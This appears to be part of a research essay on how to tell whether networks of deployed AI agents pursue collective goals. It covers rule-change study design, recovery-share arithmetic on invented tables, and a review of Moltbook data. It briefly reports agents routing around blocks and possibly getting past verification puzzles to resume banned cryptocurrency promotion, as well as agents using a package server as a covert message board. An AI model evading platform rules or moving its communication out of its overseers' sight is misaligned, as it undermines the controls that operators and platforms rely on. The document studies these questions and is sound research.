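| Exposed group | Projects whose maintainers confirm a cap of five or less and its date |
| Comparison group | Projects whose maintainers confirm that they had no cap, and that shared no contributors with capped projects in the baseline |
| Baseline | 16 February to 26 April |
| Excluded weeks | 27 April to 21 June, reported separately |
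| Follow-up | 22 June to 2 August |
| Other outcomes | Drafts, merged changes by type of task, and the same operators' submissions elsewhere |
| Method | Difference-in-differences, with an event study |
| Uncertainty | Standard errors clustered by organisation, with randomisation inference as a check |
| Placebos | Dates listed in advance, and submissions from users with nothing else open |
| If the baseline trends differ by more than 0.3 a week | Report a synthetic control beside the main estimate, because such a drift could produce an error of about 5 |
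| Data already seen | Every dataset and result the researcher has looked at before registering |

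## What an effect does and does not show about the network's goals

The most striking result a rule-change study could produce is an outcome that falls when a rule blocks one way of reaching it, then recovers because the agents reach it another way. Suppose a group of software projects stops accepting pull requests from outsiders. Outsiders' agents can still post a fix in an issue, and a maintainer can copy it into the code.

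| Agent-written fixes adopted per week (invented) | Before the block | Week 1 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' pull requests | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Outsiders' fixes posted in issues | 5 | 5 | 40 |
| Insiders' pull requests | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 95 |

The recovery share is the part of the initial loss that the network later makes up:

recovery share = (later level − lowest level) ÷ (level before − lowest level)

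The total falls from 100 fixes to 60 and then rises to 95, so the network recovers 35 of the 40 lost fixes, or 87.5 per cent.

This formula uses the old level as the counterfactual. If the total would instead have grown to 110 by week 8 without the block, the gap has shrunk from 40 to 15, and the recovery share is 1 − 15 ÷ 40, or 62.5 per cent. The share is also imprecise when the initial fall is small. If each of the three levels has an independent standard error of 4, the margin of error is about 26 percentage points with a fall of 40, but would be about 105 with a fall of 10. Picking the lowest week after seeing the data inflates the share, because part of the rebound from an unusually bad week is regression to the mean. Researchers should therefore pre-register the weeks they will compare.

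### The argument that recovery shows a goal

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water very well, but it is not an agent by this definition because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

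Applied to the invented projects, the argument runs as follows:

1. A system that changes its actions when their effects change, and so keeps reaching an outcome, is an agent that pursues that outcome.
2. The block changed the effect of an action, because an outsider's pull request no longer leads to an adopted fix.
3. The network changed its actions, and the number of adopted fixes almost returned to its old level.
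4. The network is therefore an agent that pursues adopted fixes.

A single block is not enough evidence for step 1, because Kenton and colleagues use two further tests to identify a goal. The first test breaks the link between the action and the outcome. If maintainers stopped adopting fixes from issues, agents that posted fixes there to get them adopted should stop posting. The second test separates a goal from a means to it. Suppose projects kept adopting fixes but stopped crediting contributors. If the agents then no longer looked for new routes when a project blocked the old one, they had been pursuing the credit, and the fixes were only a way to get it.

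The definition can also place agency partly outside the system being observed. If someone rewired a heater to cool the room, an installed thermostat would keep operating as before, though its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. Similarly, an operator may have told a coding agent, long before the block, to post its fix in an issue whenever a project refuses a pull request. An agent that follows this instruction after the block has not changed its policy, because the operator had already planned for a refusal.

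### From one agent to a collective

Step 4 treats thousands of agents as one system. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) sets out what would justify this. Under its definition, a group is a collective agent if a model that treats it as a single rational decision-maker predicts both the behaviour already observed and how the group would behave under a range of changes. The goal that the model assigns to the group must also rule out some behaviour, because a decision-maker that is indifferent to every outcome is consistent with any behaviour.

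Agents that share a goal don't necessarily act as one agent. In one of their examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both receive 1 if they both choose 0, both receive 2 if they both choose 1, and neither receives anything if they differ. A single decision-maker controlling both choices would always pick 1 and 1, but two separate agents can remain at 0 and 0 because an agent that switches alone gets nothing. So even proof that every agent in a network values the total number of adopted fixes would not show that the network acts as one agent. The method in *Discovering Agents* can't distinguish agents that share a goal from a single agent. It wrongly merges a human and a robot with the same goal into one agent, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge.

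Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, under certain technical conditions, a group cannot be an agent in any non-trivial sense if no member would change its policy in response to anything that happened around it. The number of adopted fixes could still recover completely in such a group, for example because every agent was already following a fixed list of fallbacks.

Their simulation shows how hard it is to establish that a group acts as a single agent. Five countries with 1,000 citizens between them voted on how much to pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict each country's choice as if the country were one decision-maker. When the median vote decided, the prediction error was 88.6 per cent lower than that of a baseline that assumed no change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, the error was 9.3 per cent higher than the baseline's. Whether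 a group resembles a single agent can therefore depend on how its members' choices are combined. The researchers fitted each model to 1,000 preference changes and tested it on another 500, whereas a rule-change study usually has only one change to analyse.

### Rival explanations of recovery

At least five other processes could produce the same recovery without any collective pursuit of the total.

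| Rival explanation | Evidence to examine | Result that favours the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Operators rewrote the instructions | Instruction histories | Agents recover only after an operator's edit |
| Each agent adapted alone | Communication between agents | Agents without contact recover just as well |
| Agents that share a model reacted alike | Differences between model families | Recovery depends on the model, whatever the agents' links |
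| New agents replaced old ones | Entry and exit | Agents present throughout do not recover |
| Queues or prices rebalanced | Speed of recovery | The total returns at the speed at which queues clear or prices adjust |

**Operators' edits.** Operators have a lot of control over deployed agents. *When Agents Talk* (2026) says operators' files define Moltbook agents' beliefs, personality and posting rules, though some operators probably leave their agents more latitude than others. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), reviewing earlier research, describes agents as resistant to changes in their environment but highly sensitive to edits of the file that sets their personality. Some agents can edit that file themselves, so a log of instructions should record who made each edit. If 28 of the 35 recovered fixes came from agents whose operators had edited their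 instructions after the block, the other agents recovered only 7 of the 40 lost fixes, or 17.5 per cent.

The agents may have adapted individually, each finding the new route because its own task was to get its fix adopted. A researcher can test this by comparing agents that can exchange messages with agents that cannot. If both groups recover equally, contact was not necessary for recovery. If the agents without contact recover less, the agents may share a goal, or they may copy one another's workarounds while each pursues its own task. Contact is also hard to rule out. The OpenAI agents, for example, used a package server as a message board.

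Agents the rule did not affect provide a more telling comparison. In the invented table, insiders' agents contributed 55 fixes a week throughout. If the total had been the network's goal, these agents could have made up some of the loss in week 1. Their steady output is therefore evidence against that goal, unless they had no spare capacity. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) looks for integration in a related way, using information theory to measure synergy, which is roughly the information that agents' behaviour carries jointly but not separately. It associates effective groups with shared objectives and complementary contributions. A rule-change study could test whether each agent's work depends on what the others have left undone. However, synergy alone would not show what the group was pursuing.

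Thousands of agents running on one model may find the same workaround within hours because they reason alike. Comparing whether agents' recovery from the rule change varies with the model they run on or with their contact with other agents can reveal this.

| Recovery share (invented) | Agents in contact with others | Agents without contact |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 93% |
| Model B | 22% | 20% |

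Here the choice of model makes a difference of 73 percentage points, and contact makes a difference of 2. Collective pursuit of a goal would be more plausible if contact made a large difference and agents on both models took part. Operators who choose model A may also write better instructions, so the comparison between models should use agents with similar instructions where possible.

**Entry and exit.** On some platforms, few of the original agents would still be active by the time the outcome recovered. Zerhoudi and colleagues followed 53,809 Moltbook agents that had acted at least five times, and 92.7 per cent of them had stopped acting more than two days before the 40-day study ended. If agents that only open pull requests leave and agents that habitually post in issues arrive, the total can recover without any agent changing its policy. Jørgensen and colleagues' proof suggests that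 such a network is not a collective agent, although the proof assumes a fixed set of members. The researcher should recalculate the recovery share using only agents active both before and after the block. However, operators may have launched some of the new agents in response to the rule.

In the invented case, the gap fell from 40 to 5 in seven weeks, halving about every two and a third weeks. If these projects normally clear their queues in four days, the queues would have settled long before week 8, so rebalancing probably doesn't explain such a slow recovery. The speed of recovery is weaker evidence that the agents were pursuing a common goal, because a network with such a goal could respond quickly or slowly.

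If a marketplace bans some agents and prices fall as a result, other agents may buy more, and total sales may partly recover even though no agent is aiming for that. Whether this is an alternative to saying that the network has a goal depends on what "goal" means. Jørgensen and colleagues mention a market of buyers and sellers as a group that people might view as a collective agent, even though its members want different things. If a model with a single goal predicted the market's response to many changes, the market would meet their definition. Someone who thinks a goal must be represented in an agent's instructions or reasoning would disagree, and data on total sales could not settle the dispute.

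### Instructions and behaviour on Moltbook

Zerhoudi and colleagues' April 2026 study is the closest existing evidence on how far a deployed network follows its instructions. Their six before-and-after comparisons, described earlier, used 1,312,238 posts, the comments on them and 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files. They conclude that posting volume, spam and upvotes depend on the instructions, because all three changed when the files did. Some behaviour persisted through all six changes, such as an agreeable tone and a similar vocabulary in every community, and they attribute this to the underlying language models.

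The evidence that instructions influence agents is substantial but uneven. Posting fell sharply after the March checklist advised against posting for its own sake. The same revision made replying to activity on one's own posts the top priority, but the share of threads in which the author took part fell from 13.1 to 12.7 per cent. It also told agents to upvote whatever they enjoyed, and the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4 to 4.8 per cent while the share of posts with one fell from 62.5 to 60.9 per cent. These figures cover only four days after the change, but they don't support the study's claim that agents act on guidance once it becomes an explicit step in their checklist.

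The evidence about models is weaker. Tone and vocabulary persisted through all six changes, but none of the changes told agents to alter them, so instructions might still change them. Zerhoudi and colleagues also attribute agents' absence from the threads they started to the models in one passage and to the missing checklist step in another. Their data include the platform's instructions but not the operators' own, and few agents disclosed their model, so the study could not directly separate the influence of models from that of instructions.

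#### The return of cryptocurrency posts

One of the six comparisons shows something like a recovery. Cryptocurrency posts made up 40.5 per cent of Moltbook's general forum in the week before the ban on promoting cryptocurrency there. Their share had fallen to 15.1 per cent by the week before 25 February, when Moltbook introduced verification puzzles and loosened its rules on following. It rose to 53.1 per cent in the week after those changes. By this measure, the recovery share is (53.1 − 15.1) ÷ (40.5 − 15.1), or about 150 per cent.

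Counting posts gives a very different result. If the general forum received 63.4 per cent of all posts in those later weeks, as it did over the whole study, cryptocurrency posts rose from about 1,200 a day to 10,600. There were 24,055 a day before the ban, so only about 41 per cent of the drop was recovered. However, the pre-ban figure is too high a baseline because posting surged that week.

Neither figure shows that agents found another route to a goal. The prohibited posting resumed in the same forum. Its return coincided with the changes of 25 February, and Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that agents got round the puzzles or took advantage of the looser rules. Two-thirds of posts were awaiting verification that week, so many of the counted posts may not have been visible to other agents. New agents may have written much of the material. Researchers could use the dataset released by Zerhoudi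 and colleagues to check how many of these posts came from agents that had promoted cryptocurrency before the ban.

### One rule change or many

A sceptic can object that no single rule change could settle whether a network has a goal, because several goals and several mechanisms fit any one response. The voting model of Jørgensen and colleagues illustrates the problem. A country's pollution *q* depends on total world pollution *Q*:

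q = α ÷ 2 − δ × Q

Here α measures how much the country gains from polluting and δ how much it minds the total, both relative to its own costs. Suppose *q* is 10 when *Q* is 50 (invented numbers). The country could have α = 30 and δ = 0.1, or α = 40 and δ = 0.2, and one observation can't distinguish them. If a change in other countries then lowers *Q* to 40 and *q* rises to 11, only α = 30 and δ = 0.1 fits. The second observation helps because the change did not affect the country's own preferences.

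Several rule changes can narrow the explanations for a network's recovery in the same way, if the changes differ from one another. The table compares two explanations of the hypothetical recovery.

| Later change | If the network pursues the total | If each agent pursues its own fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Projects close the issue route too | Agents look for a third route | Agents look for a third route |
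| A new block covers only half of the agents | The other half do more | The other half do not change |
| Maintainers write 40 extra fixes a week themselves | Agents do less | Agents do not change |
| Agents lose contact with one another | Recovery weakens | Recovery does not change |

The other three changes can help distinguish collective pursuit from individual adaptation, but closing another route cannot, however often a platform does it. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher initially gives collective pursuit a probability of 5 per cent, and that each result is three times as likely under collective pursuit as under individual adaptation. One such result raises the probability to about 14 per cent, and three independent ones raise it to about 59 per cent. Results from the same platform and the same operators are rarely independent, so the true increase would be smaller. The researcher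 must also check the remaining alternative explanations. For example, agents outside a block might do more only because their queues became shorter.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects more radically that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Kenton and colleagues concede part of this. In their method, whether a variable counts as a decision or a goal depends on which other variables the researcher includes, and grouping the variables differently may affect whether the method finds an agent. Repeated rule changes do not remove that dependence, but they do allow the narrower claim that a model with a stated goal and stated variables predicts the next response better than rival models do. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) provides a formal measure of this kind, which gives a degree of goal-directedness instead of a yes or no.

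For the comparison to be fair, the researcher should publish each model's prediction before the next rule takes effect. The rule changes should also come close together, because after a year operators may have replaced most of the language models and many of the agents, and the researcher would be testing a different network.
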